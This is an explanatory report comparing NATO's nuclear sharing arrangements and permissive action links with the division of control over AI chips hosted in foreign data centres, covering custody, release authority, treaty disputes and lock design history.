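# NATO nuclear sharing as a model for dividing control of AI compute hosted abroad

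## What is nuclear sharing, and why compare it with AI data centres?

Nuclear sharing is the NATO arrangement in which the United States stores nuclear bombs at air bases in allied states, and allied air forces train to drop them if the alliance goes to war. The United States keeps custody of the bombs, meaning that it legally possesses them and US Air Force personnel guard them. No ally can use a bomb without release, meaning the US president's permission and the codes that make the weapon usable. The host state, where the bombs are stored, provides the base and in most cases the aircraft and pilots.

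In *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2023) define nuclear sharing as an arrangement in which non-nuclear countries operate specially configured launchers that would carry a nuclear-armed state's weapons in time of war. They say it is a common misconception that one country simply hands its weapons, or the authority to launch them, to another. One country owns dangerous and valuable weapons kept on land that another controls, and coded locks inside the bombs help prevent the host from using them.

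Some AI data centres divide control in a similar way. A foreign company or government owns the chips, while the host state controls the land, the electricity supply and policing outside the site. Few publications compare this arrangement with nuclear sharing in detail.

### The bombs and where they are

The United States does not say how many nuclear bombs it keeps in Europe, so outside researchers estimate the number from budgets, official statements and satellite images. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 100, at six bases in five countries. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives a range of 100 to 120 as of January 2026. All of them are B61-12s, a recent version of a bomb dropped from aircraft. The B61-12 has a tail kit that steers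 it and a yield of up to 50 kilotons, roughly three times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The table combines 2023 estimates for each base with the aircraft each base relies on in 2026. The European total stayed at about 100 between those years.

| Base | Host state | Estimated bombs | Aircraft that would carry them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel | Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian F-16 |
| Büchel | Germany | 10–15 | German Tornado |
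| Volkel | Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch F-35A |
| Ghedi | Italy | 10–15 | Italian Tornado |
| Aviano | Italy | 20–30 | US F-16 |
| Incirlik | Turkey | 20–30 | US aircraft, which would have to fly in; Turkish F-16s in reserve |

On these numbers, only about half of the bombs are meant for allied pilots to deliver. At Aviano the United States owns the bombs and flies the aircraft, and Italy provides the base. Turkey does not let the United States station aircraft permanently at Incirlik, so in a crisis American jets would have to fly in to collect the bombs, or a transport plane would have to take them elsewhere. Greece keeps a reserve squadron for the nuclear mission but hosts no bombs. Every host except Turkey is buying the F-35A, an American stealth fighter, to continue in the role.

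The difference between 100 and 120 is due to one base in eastern England, RAF Lakenheath. William Alberque argues in *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath* that the United States flew an unknown number of B61-12s there between 15 and 18 July 2025, the first on British soil since 2008. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks the world's arsenals, doubted this. They expected the US Air Force to finish a security perimeter around the nuclear area first, as at the other European bases, but it had yet to build one around 22 aircraft shelters. Kristensen and colleagues leave the question open and estimate that Lakenheath will hold about 20 bombs once construction is complete. Britain, which has its own nuclear-armed submarines, announced in June 2025 that it would buy 12 F-35As and join the sharing mission with its own pilots in the 2030s.

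The present arrangement is a remnant of the Cold War deployment. The first American warheads arrived in Europe in September 1954, and by 1971 there were more than 7,000. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the United States withdrew its ground-launched and naval tactical weapons from 1991, which left 700 bombs. That number fell to 480 by 2000 and to 180 around 2007. Any lesson for AI must therefore rest on a record that covers seventy years and a much larger and messier deployment than the one in the table.

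### The 2026 talks on new hosts

For most of those decades the number of host countries fell, but in 2026 governments began to discuss adding more. *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says* (Höller, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* account of talks inside NATO on sending dual-capable aircraft, jets that can carry conventional or nuclear bombs, to additional countries. Poland and the Baltic states showed the most interest. The newspaper's sources said the offer was meant to reassure allies who feared that Washington, while cutting its conventional forces in Europe, might leave them to defend themselves alone. One source said no agreement was imminent.

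Poland and Lithuania confirmed within days that they were taking part in discussions (Ciobanu, McNeil and Toropin, 2026, *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence*), but Poland denied any plan to host the weapons. Its deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, called hosting "an extremely serious matter" because of its political consequences. This was a retreat from the position of former president Andrzej Duda, who had openly invited American bombs.

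By late August the Polish position had hardened. According to Spider's Web's *Co z amerykańską bronią jądrową w Polsce?* (2026), the government wanted a deeper part in NATO's nuclear deterrence but no B61 bombs stored on Polish territory, and saw no contradiction in that. Existing arrangements allow a state to contribute without storing weapons, and Poland already belongs to a group of allies whose conventional aircraft would support a nuclear strike. However, Kubik's *Bitwa o broń jądrową dla Polski* (2026) reported that the ministry's declarations had set off a political storm and that Poland's participation in nuclear sharing was uncertain.

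Finland's parliament voted on 17 June to lift the country's ban on nuclear weapons, and Russia had already warned that it would respond if any were placed there. The next day, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plans Review of Force Posture in Europe* (2026), the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a six-month review of American bases and forces in Europe. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every member state except France, met the same day and issued its first public statement on nuclear deterrence since 2007.

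In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced a French alternative called "forward deterrence", which could send French nuclear strike aircraft to allied countries for limited periods. Poland has signed up for it while also talking to Washington. A state that depends on a weapon it cannot use alone has reason to want more than one supplier, as does a state that depends on foreign-owned chips.

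### Chips, weights and hosted compute

An AI chip is a processor that performs enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Building and running an AI model consists mostly of such calculations. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips. Because chips differ in power, analysts often measure computing capacity, usually called "compute", in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

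Developers train a model by running vast quantities of data through chips, which adjust billions or even trillions of numbers until the model performs well. Those numbers are the model weights. Anyone who copies them has the model and can run it on other suitable chips anywhere. Unlike a bomb, weights can be stolen without removing the originals. Chips are closer to bombs in this respect, since taking them means carrying them off or occupying the building.

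An AI data centre houses chips along with their cooling and power supply, and builders state its size in megawatts of electricity. In *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) take 100 megawatts as their standard case. That is about what 80,000 American homes use but, in their view, too small for training the most advanced models. They value such a site at roughly $10 billion over its life, with revenue of nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. The site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI calls Stargate was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025, on more than 200 megawatts.

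A few owners hold most of this capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. They also report that in 2025 the United States hosted around 75 per cent of high-performance AI compute and the European Union less than 5 per cent. These national shares count chips by location. American companies also own chips abroad, so the American-owned share is probably higher. Italy, which has two of the six bomb bases, has no publicly known major concentration of AI chips in operation.

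Hosted compute consists of chips located in one state but owned or controlled by a foreign company, a foreign government or, in some proposals, an international body. American companies already have a lot of capacity at home, and they build abroad mainly for speed. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay in starting up costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $543 million in lifetime value, while a doubling of electricity prices costs $441 million. A delay reduces revenue, and a company that develops its own models also falls behind competitors. Chips cost much the same everywhere and account for most of the spending, so cheap land or labour abroad matters much less than an early connection to power.

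On that measure, the United Arab Emirates is slightly ahead of the United States, taking about 22 months to get from project approval to running chips, compared with 24. Most other countries in the study need two to three years. The American position is also fragile, because grids are filling up, permits are slowing down and local opposition is growing, while the Gulf states offer energy and capital to developers who build there. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth place in the study's ranking, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

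The study acknowledges that these rankings rest on public data and many contestable assumptions. The 22-month figure leaves out possible delays from the war in Iran, and an extra year and a half would move the Emirates down to fourth. The war also shows that a country where data centres can be built quickly may not be a safe place to keep the chips.

### Three fears

Three fears attach to hosted compute, and each has a counterpart on the air bases.

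The government that signed the contract, a faction that has overthrown it, or an invading army might seize the data centre. Whoever held it would have chips worth billions of dollars and perhaps the models as well, if the weights were stored there unprotected. American nuclear bombs in Europe have always faced a similar danger, because small American units guard them deep inside other countries' territory.

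**Misuse** is the use of the compute for a purpose that the owner or the host never accepted, while the site stays in the same hands. An employee could run a forbidden job, a customer could rent chips under a false name and train a model to attack computer networks, or officials of either state could secretly order work that the agreement rules out. The nuclear equivalent is an unauthorised launch by a rogue crew or an ally acting alone.

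The owner of the compute, or the owner's government, might refuse or withdraw permission to use it, cutting off the host. An ally in nuclear sharing runs a comparable risk, because it buys aircraft and trains pilots for a mission that depends on the US president's consent. In peacetime, though, the bombs are meant to stay locked, whereas a data centre is in constant use, so a host whose hospitals, ministries or companies had come to rely on one would feel a cut-off at once.

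Owners worry mostly about seizure and misuse, while hosts worry about being cut off. A single device can affect all three risks. Engineers have proposed locks that would let an owner disable a chip remotely. An owner could use such a lock to disable stolen chips, but also to cut off a host whose chips had not been stolen.

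## Who controls a US bomb on an allied base, and who can use it?

An ally can drop an American bomb only after the US president releases it, but the president cannot make the ally's pilots take off. Each government can therefore veto a strike by the ally's aircraft. The vetoes are unequal because the United States can also remove the bomb and drop it from its own aircraft.

At Büchel Air Base in western Germany, German Tornados would carry the bombs. Kleine Brogel, Volkel and Ghedi work in much the same way. The agreements for these bases are classified, so much of the evidence on procedure comes from declassified Cold War papers.

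### In the vault

In peacetime the bomb is locked in a vault beneath the floor of a concrete aircraft shelter, in the same building as an aircraft that could carry it. An elevator raises the vault to floor level, and opening it takes special consoles and software. *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 shelters at Büchel have such vaults. Each vault can hold four bombs but probably holds one or two. According to HigherGov's *Theater Nuclear Weapon Storage & Security System*, a summary of a US Air Force budget line, the vaults were designed in the 1980s and reached the bases in the 1990s.

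An American unit, the 702nd Munitions Support Squadron, looks after the bombs at Büchel. Air & Space Forces Magazine has put its strength at about 140 military and civilian staff, including security forces and maintenance and communications specialists. Sister squadrons serve the three similar bases. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Inside the Strike Mission* (2025), their task is to "receive, store, maintain, control and employ" the weapons. Kristensen and colleagues write that the squadron would hand custody to the host's air force if Washington ordered it to.

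Germany owns the base at Büchel where the Americans live and work, and a German air wing runs it. In 1961, according to a congressional record that Kristensen and colleagues cite, the ally was responsible for the security of the weapons, although at least one American custodian stayed with them at all times. Today German and American staff control access together, but the documents that would show exactly how they divide guard duty remain classified.

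While the bomb is in the vault, the United States can prevent its use by leaving it there. It can also fly the bombs home on the C-17A, the only transport aircraft the US Air Force authorises to carry them. Several bases have recently built walled loading pads that hide these movements. The German government cannot make the Americans open a vault. German troops could overpower the guards, but the bomb would still be secured by its permissive action link, a coded lock inside it.

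But the host can end the arrangement by political decision. In January 2020 the Belgian parliament narrowly rejected a resolution to remove the American bombs. Two of the three parties that formed Germany's government in 2021 had campaigned to remove the weapons from the country, but the coalition agreement kept them there.

### Consultation and release

NATO allies are supposed to discuss a nuclear strike before it happens. In the early Cold War, the European allies pressed the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons without asking them. The United States wanted to keep its freedom of action, and under the Athens Guidelines of 1962 it would consult its allies only "if time permitted". In 1968 the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected, meaning those that would supply the warheads, the aircraft or the territory. Majnemer's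 *A Nuclear Veto?*, a study of who can block the use of these bombs, notes that this fell short of a formal veto.

The main forum for such discussion is the Nuclear Planning Group, which NATO founded in 1966. According to NATO, it first met in Washington in April 1967, with seven defence ministers present. The United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, and other allies took one-year turns in the remaining three, a rotation that had ended by 1979. The group gave the allies a part in planning, whereas the proposed Multilateral Force, a missile fleet with crews from several nations, might have given them weapons of their own.

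The group works mostly in peacetime, on policy, the size and type of forces, and exercises. In its June statement, NATO (2026) promised to strengthen "its nuclear planning capacity". In UK Defence Journal's *NATO issues first nuclear statement in message to Moscow*, a senior official said this meant having plans and communications that let allies decide "at the speed of relevance".

On paper, the group also has a say in wartime use. According to a 2022 NATO factsheet, a nuclear mission needs the group's explicit approval as well as authorisation from the US president and the British prime minister. Kristensen and colleagues find the prime minister's role puzzling, since the bombs are American. They also doubt that all the allies could agree unless an enemy had already used nuclear weapons against one of them. Majnemer doubts that they would agree even then, because some governments might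 prefer a conventional reply after a limited Russian strike or in a war that Russia was losing.

If the group refused, the president could still act. NATO owns no nuclear weapons and cannot order their use. But the allies that support nuclear strikes with conventional aircraft, including Poland, Denmark, Hungary and the Czech Republic, might withhold refuelling, reconnaissance and attacks on air defences. The United States could then use its own aircraft for those tasks, and some allies might help anyway.

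NATO (2026) says on its policy page that the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of the bombs and that allies keep political control "at all times and under all circumstances". These claims are consistent only if political control means a share in making policy. As a group, the allies have no physical means of keeping a bomb in its vault or getting one out.

The US president decides whether to release the bombs, and an ally can't force that decision, even if the ally is under attack. Under the arrangement NATO adopted in December 1957, the president could delegate the decision in wartime to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, a post that an American officer has always held. The warheads had to stay apart from the aircraft or missiles until the United States released them, and NATO would then control them. The lock codes now make this rule much harder to break than it was in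 1957, when it relied on guards and procedure.

Majnemer separates positive control, the ability to make a weapon usable, from negative control, the ability to prevent its use. Only the United States has positive control over these bombs. Once the president has released them, negative control depends on who flies the aircraft.

### On the aircraft

Once release was authorised, the American squadron would hand the bomb to the German wing, and loaders would attach it to a Tornado. The two forces practise this together. A photograph in *Allies in Action* (Daigle, 2025) shows an American and a German loader preparing to inspect a Tornado during an exercise at Büchel in June 2025. NATO rehearses the wider operation each autumn, without live weapons, in an exercise called Steadfast Noon. The 2025 exercise involved 71 aircraft from 14 countries.

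During the Cold War, some American and allied aircraft stood on alert with bombs already attached. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nukes for NATO* (2010) reports that American F-16 crews on alert had to show that they could take off within 15 minutes of an order. In 1960, a US congressional committee found that allies could in some cases launch the weapons on their own. The custodian beside a loaded aircraft was often the only real obstacle. These findings led President Kennedy to suspend further deployments until the weapons were more secure, and led to the coded locks.

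NATO later ended the rapid alerts. By 2002 it measured the readiness of its nuclear-capable aircraft in months, according to Degtyarev and Semenov in *Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, a chapter from the PIR Center, a Russian non-proliferation institute. An ally today would therefore have to receive the bomb and load it before using it, which gives both governments more time to change their minds than they had when bombs hung under waiting aircraft.

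At this stage the German government could order its air force to stand down. The United States would have released the bomb, but no German aircraft would carry it. Individual soldiers might also refuse. Germany's 2008 legal guidelines for its soldiers forbade them to take part in using nuclear weapons. The 2018 revision reportedly dropped that rule, presumably so that Tornado crews could carry out the mission.

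Majnemer gives several reasons why a host might refuse. All the hosts now lie well behind NATO's eastern front, so they have less to fear from a sudden invasion than West Germany once had, and more reason to worry about being drawn into a nuclear war. In a survey she cites, most German and Dutch respondents opposed using nuclear weapons even in response to a Russian nuclear strike. A host needs a real veto to be sure that nobody will start a nuclear war from its territory against its wishes, but an enemy that expects a veto has less reason to fear the bombs.

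Once the aircraft takes off, an allied crew has physical control of the bomb, and no American is on board. Degtyarev and Semenov describe a computer system on the aircraft that the crew uses to arm the bomb and would use to enter the unlocking code. A crew with both the bomb and a valid code needs nothing more from Washington. Either government could order the aircraft to turn back, and the crew could refuse to drop the bomb. But the lock would not stop a crew from attacking the wrong target or ignoring a recall, so the safeguard at that point is military discipline.

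Once the host had permission, the owner of a data centre abroad would be in a better position than the owner of a bomb. A bomb needs permission only once, but chips run for years, so an owner able to withdraw permission could do so in the middle of a job, long after the host had started using them.

### When the United States acts alone

The host's veto covers the host's aircraft. It gives Italy nothing at Aviano, where only American crews would fly the mission.

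No American fighters are based at Incirlik, so Turkey could try to keep aircraft from flying in or the bombs from leaving. At Büchel and the three similar bases, the United States could decline to hand over its bombs and send its own aircraft to collect them. A host could close its airspace or block vehicles on the base. Majnemer considers it unclear whether any host would be willing or able to obstruct American forces this way.

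Host countries have tried to close this gap with written promises. In 1958 Britain negotiated the Murphy–Dean agreement, which set out how the British and US governments would jointly authorise a launch. Italy bargained hard for an agreement in 1962 stating that the decision to use American weapons stored there would be taken "only in agreement with the Governments of Italy and the United States". West Germany obtained a more limited promise of consultation in 1968.

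In Canada, practice departed from such promises. Opposition leader Lester Pearson told voters in 1963 that "a Canadian finger would be on the safety catch". He became prime minister that year and secured a clause requiring both governments to authorise use. The Canadian military had advised against it, arguing that the two governments would have no time to agree because the weapons were meant to shoot down Soviet bombers. In 1965 the two countries listed emergencies, such as a Soviet attack on North America, in which the commander of their joint air defence could use the weapons without Canadian approval.

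An owner of hosted compute could also get around the host by copying the model's weights home, but the chips would stay in the host country.

### Thor and Jupiter

Around 1960 some hosts had a stronger position. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain had 60 Thor missiles at airfields in England that could reach the western Soviet Union. The Royal Air Force owned and operated the missiles, and the United States owned the nuclear warheads. A launch needed two physical keys. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

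The United States placed 30 similar missiles, called Jupiters, in Italy and 15 in Turkey. Majnemer notes that the Italian Jupiters, in place from 1960 to 1963, needed keys from both Italian and American personnel. They were the only American weapons in Italy with this physical safeguard, and Italy had to trust the 1962 agreement for the rest. The same principle applied in Turkey, but Turkish crews were only beginning to take over from Americans in October 1962.

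Dual-key missiles required the two governments to agree at the same place and at almost the same moment. With today's bombs, the United States consents first by releasing the weapon, and the host then consents by flying the aircraft.

An American officer at a Thor site had a key and a warhead but could not launch the missile without the British crew. The Americans could have removed the warhead, but it would have been useless without a suitable missile. A B61 bomb, by contrast, fits several kinds of aircraft, including those the US Air Force flies, so calling today's arrangement "dual-key" overstates the host's power.

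The old system protected the owner less well, however. One officer held the American key at the launch site, surrounded by foreign troops, and a host willing to use force could have taken it. Coded locks solved this problem by letting the United States keep the codes elsewhere, so a host that seizes a base today gets the bombs without the codes.

The table compares the arrangements.

| Function | Bombs for allied aircraft (Büchel, Kleine Brogel, Volkel, Ghedi) | Bombs for US aircraft (Aviano) | Thor missiles in Britain, about 1960 |
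|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | United States | United States | Warhead: United States; missile: Britain |
| Guarding | US squadron holds the bombs; host helps to secure the base | US forces hold the bombs; Italy is the host state | US personnel held the warheads; British forces guarded the site |
| Site | Host | Italy | Britain |
| Delivery | Host's aircraft and crews | US aircraft and crews | British launch crews |
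| Permission | US president; NATO policy also calls for allied approval | US president; NATO policy also calls for allied approval | Both governments, each with a key |
| Host's physical means of stopping a strike | Refuse to fly; obstruct American movements | Obstruct American movements | Refuse to turn the key |

### The agreements behind the bases

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 keeps nuclear weapons in American hands, but Section 144b allows the government to share some nuclear information with allies. An ally's pilots need this information to train for the mission, and its officers need it to plan.

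Kristensen and colleagues describe three kinds of agreement between the United States and an ally. A cooperation agreement allows the exchange of nuclear information. A stockpile agreement covers the weapons, including how the United States brings them in, stores, guards and releases them. A service-level agreement, between the two countries' armed forces, sets out the detailed procedures. The service-level agreements are highly classified, but some of their code names are public, such as Toolchest for Germany and Stone Ax for Italy.

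This layering lets governments divide the work in different ways. Alberque (2026), in *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing*, notes that a country could host bombs without flying them, as Turkey does, and would then not need a service-level agreement. He also argues that an ally without bombs on its soil could have its F-35As certified for the mission without a new cooperation or stockpile agreement. That would suit Poland, which wants a deeper role without the bombs.

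During the Cold War, one country sometimes owned the weapons, another provided the land and a third would have used them. France, the Netherlands, Canada and Britain signed agreements that let their forces in West Germany draw on American weapons stored there. Hosted compute could be split in a similar way, with an American company owning chips in the Gulf and renting them to a customer in Europe.

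Written agreements have not always kept officials within the law. The congressional committee that examined the alert aircraft in 1960 also found that the Pentagon had made cooperation and stockpile agreements outside the recognised legal channels and without telling Congress.

### The dispute over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows five countries to have nuclear weapons. Under Article I, those countries promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, "or control over such weapons or explosive devices directly, or indirectly". Under Article II, the other members, including Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Turkey, promise not to receive or acquire nuclear weapons.

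NATO (2024) argues that the arrangements comply with Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the United States keeps full custody and control of the bombs, so no transfer takes place. It adds that the weapons arrived long before the treaty and that the negotiators took them into account. On this reading, an ally may host the bombs, train to drop them and even veto their use, as long as it cannot use them without the United States.

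The negotiating record gives this argument some support. Kristensen and colleagues report that in 1966 the Soviet Union told the Americans it had no objection to allies planning and consulting together. The United States promised never to give up its veto over launching its own weapons. The two governments then wrote Articles I and II together. Moscow's main aim was to keep West Germany from gaining control of nuclear weapons.

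Degtyarev and Semenov accept that there was an understanding but call it tacit. The Americans told Moscow how they interpreted the treaty and did not ask it to agree in public. In May 1967 the Soviet representative said his government did not consider itself bound by "unilateral interpretations". Many details of nuclear sharing were also secret, although American newspapers had described the general arrangement by 1965.

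If an American squadron gave a bomb and its code to a German crew in wartime, this would be hard to describe as anything but a transfer, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans. The United States held that the treaty would no longer apply. Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in 1966 that the treaty's purpose was to prevent nuclear war, so once a general war had begun, that purpose would have failed and a nuclear state would be free to arm its allies. The treaty's text contains no such exception, so the American case depends on an interpretation that other members never formally accepted.

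Russia began to object openly in 2014 or 2015. It argues that the United States gives its allies indirect control in peacetime, through training and planning, and would give them direct control in war. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 states, also considers nuclear sharing a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as do China, Iran and Cuba. NATO claims that all parties to the treaty long accepted the arrangements, but Degtyarev and Semenov trace complaints at the treaty's review conferences back to 1985. They also argue that a private understanding between Washington and Moscow cannot settle the matter for more than 180 other parties.

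NATO's argument is strong in peacetime, when the allies have neither custody of the bombs nor the codes, but much weaker in a war where the sharing plan is carried out as intended, because the plan ends with the US giving the bomb to the ally.

Russia weakened its own position in 2023, when President Vladimir Putin announced that he would station nuclear weapons in Belarus. He said that Russia would do what the United States had done for decades "without violating our obligations". Russia has since given Belarus missile launchers that can carry nuclear warheads and has trained its crews. In December 2025 Kristensen and colleagues still could not tell whether the warheads had arrived. Belarusian President Alexander Lukashenko claims a veto over their use, but outside researchers think Russia controls the warheads.

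The treaty restricts who may control a nuclear weapon. NATO's legal defence works only if the host cannot use a bomb alone, so the United States would abandon that defence if it gave Germany the codes in peacetime. Even a hint of such a change is sensitive, and in June 2026 the senior official quoted in UK Defence Journal dismissed any suggestion that NATO's talks had touched on transferring American weapons to allies. No comparable treaty covers AI chips, so an owner and a host could legally share control of a data centre in ways that nuclear allies cannot.

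## How does a permissive action link work?

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Unless someone enters the right code, it blocks a step the weapon must complete before it can arm. The engineering details are secret, but declassified papers show why the United States built the lock, what its designers expected of it and where they thought it fell short.

### The inspection of 1960

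The demand for a lock came from the joint congressional committee that oversaw the American nuclear programme. In 1958, defence officials had assured it that the nuclear parts of weapons in Europe would stay apart from the aircraft and missiles meant to carry them. But according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), NATO's supreme commander decided in January 1960 to put strike forces on alert with complete weapons aboard, and the new procedures took effect that July. The committee complained that the Pentagon should have told it promptly.

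In November and December 1960, a group led by Representative Chet Holifield inspected 15 nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went along as a consultant. At a German airfield the visitors saw an armed alert aircraft with a German pilot in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. They asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without American permission. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb. The story comes from later retellings, and its exact details are uncertain.

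NATO's military headquarters defined custody as enough control that nobody could get at a weapon without using force. It did not specify how much force, so a single sentry could satisfy the definition. In September 1962, at a closed session of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), Holifield said the Americans had "just a token custody" of some weapons. He feared espionage and sabotage in countries with unstable governments, and mentioned the danger of a "Colonel's Revolt". One base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

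The committee's study listed six options, including storing the warheads apart from the aircraft again and giving the weapons to the allies outright. A lock allowed the bombs to stay on the aircraft, ready for use, and put the main American safeguard inside the weapon instead of on the runway.

### Kennedy's order

During the trip Agnew had suggested an electronic device with a master control held by Americans. Los Alamos and Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, worked out a design. A January 1961 laboratory memorandum described a two-part prototype. Soldiers would send a code through a connector on the outside of the weapon, and a hard-to-reach decoder inside would keep the arming circuits disconnected until it received the right code.

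John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961. On 6 April he issued a directive on protecting the weapons in NATO Europe from unauthorised use, according to the *NSAM List*, an index of national security action memoranda. A year later he approved more weapons for allied forces and told the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, to develop permissive action links urgently.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, then reviewed the options in a memorandum of 29 May 1962, which Kennedy attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Wiesner set out four possible objectives for a lock, each technically harder than the one before:

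1. stopping a mentally disturbed individual;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of US control;
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
4. making sure that nobody could use a weapon after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought existing safeguards met the first objective in part. He said the fourth could not be met without further development, because it required a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. He recommended research on such a weapon but did not want to wait for the results, because simpler equipment was almost ready to install.

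He gave Kennedy five programmes to choose from.

| Weapons covered | Expected completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey; bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
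| The same, plus US forces' weapons committed to NATO, except those on US systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| The same, plus US weapons in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

On 6 June Kennedy chose the largest option. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme the government's highest priority.

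Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical switch that needed a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take the switch, so they would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Short-range missiles and eight-inch artillery shells would also get combination locks. The programme left out the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon, because its very small size made it difficult to lock.

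Wiesner called the handling of the codes a "communication and management problem". Any level of command could hold them. If the president gave the code to the American officer beside the weapon, Wiesner wrote, readiness and control would return to what they had been before the lock was installed. The lock could therefore give Washington strong control or very little, depending on who held the codes.

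### Codes, attempts and tampering

Much of the public understanding of the lock comes from *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin. He has never held a security clearance and worked from libraries, Sandia's technical publications and freedom-of-information requests. The table gives the main types of lock whose code length is public.

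| Type | Code | Examples of weapons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three to five digits | Artillery shells, demolition charges, older short-range missiles | Physically blocks a part of the arming process; on some models two people could each hold half the code |
| Category A | One four-digit code | Pershing missile | Crews plugged in a portable device to enter the code |
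| Category B | One four-digit code | Several bombs, including an early B61 | Pilots could enter the code from the cockpit; later models limited wrong attempts |
| Category D | Six digits, with six valid unlocking codes | Later B61s, Lance missile, newer artillery shells | Limited attempts; separate codes for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Newer weapons | Similar to Category D |

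A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, a six-digit code has a million and a twelve-digit code has a trillion. Bellovin writes that the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong codes. If a lock accepts *m* different codes of *n* digits and allows *k* attempts, someone guessing at random has a chance of about *k* × *m* / 10ⁿ of opening it. The real limit on attempts is secret, but with ten attempts and six valid codes, the chance would be about 1 in 17,000 for six digits and 1 in 17 billion for twelve.

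Several valid codes let commanders unlock different groups of weapons with a single transmission. Other codes relock the weapon, change its code or test the lock. Soldiers can practise with a training code that produces a realistic response but leaves the weapon locked. Other commands disable the weapon, in some designs so badly that only a factory could repair it. A guard force about to lose a base could therefore disable the bombs without moving them.

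The first locks were attached to the weapon's circuits, and designers soon saw that a skilled person might bypass them without the code. They moved the lock deep into the weapon and later enclosed the sensitive parts in a protective skin. From 1961, scientists at the Livermore laboratory stopped trying to build an indestructible lock and worked on making the weapon useless to anyone who tampered with it. By 1964 they had shown that this could work. If someone tampers with a later weapon of this kind, it must go back to the factory before it can explode as designed.

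By 1987, American specialists believed that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national weapons laboratory could not set off one of these weapons without the code, though outsiders cannot check this. Bellovin concluded that people could have bypassed the early locks with difficulty, and that the Category F lock appears to resist being bypassed.

The lock also works separately from the weapon's safety devices, which prevent accidental explosions. One of these devices responds only to a particular electrical signal that no fire, crash or short circuit is likely to produce. The pattern of that signal is not classified, because keeping it secret would not help prevent accidents. The codes for a permissive action link must be secret because the link has to stop people from using the weapon without authorization.

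The codes, the types of lock and the limits on attempts are documented, but how the later locks work inside is mostly conjecture. Bellovin's best guess is that the older ones used rotating switches like those in wartime cipher machines and that newer ones use a microprocessor. He also considered whether the lock might encrypt information that the weapon needs to fire, but he found no published evidence for most versions of this idea.

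### The order and the code

The United States uses one set of codes to prove to a bomber crew that an order to attack is genuine and another to unlock the weapons. The card that the president carries has the codes that prove who is giving the order, but not the unlock codes. Encrypted copies of the unlock codes are kept at air bases, according to Bellovin, and the president's message could carry the key that decrypts them.

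Distributing the unlocking codes widely makes them easier to steal or misuse, but if only a few headquarters hold them, an enemy could destroy those headquarters and leave every weapon locked. American planners gave high priority to surviving an attack, so they distributed the codes more widely than concern about theft alone would suggest, but they did not give them to the commanders of individual weapons. The government still keeps secret how far presidents have delegated the separate codes that authorise an attack.

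### The disputed link to public-key cryptography

Some cryptographers believe that Kennedy's order led to the invention of public-key cryptography, which uses a pair of keys, one published and one secret. It makes possible digital signatures, which only the holder of the secret key can produce and anyone with the public key can check. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published these ideas in 1976. British government cryptographers had secretly discovered public-key encryption a few years earlier, but Bellovin says they did not invent digital signatures.

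Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), claimed without giving evidence that the NSA had public-key cryptography a decade before Diffie and Hellman. At a colloquium in 1993, Jim Frazer, a retired senior NSA cryptographer, said that Memorandum 160 was the basis for the agency's invention. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer who had worked on nuclear command and control at Sandia, agreed. Simmons had told the audience five minutes earlier that he first learned of public-key cryptography from a magazine column.

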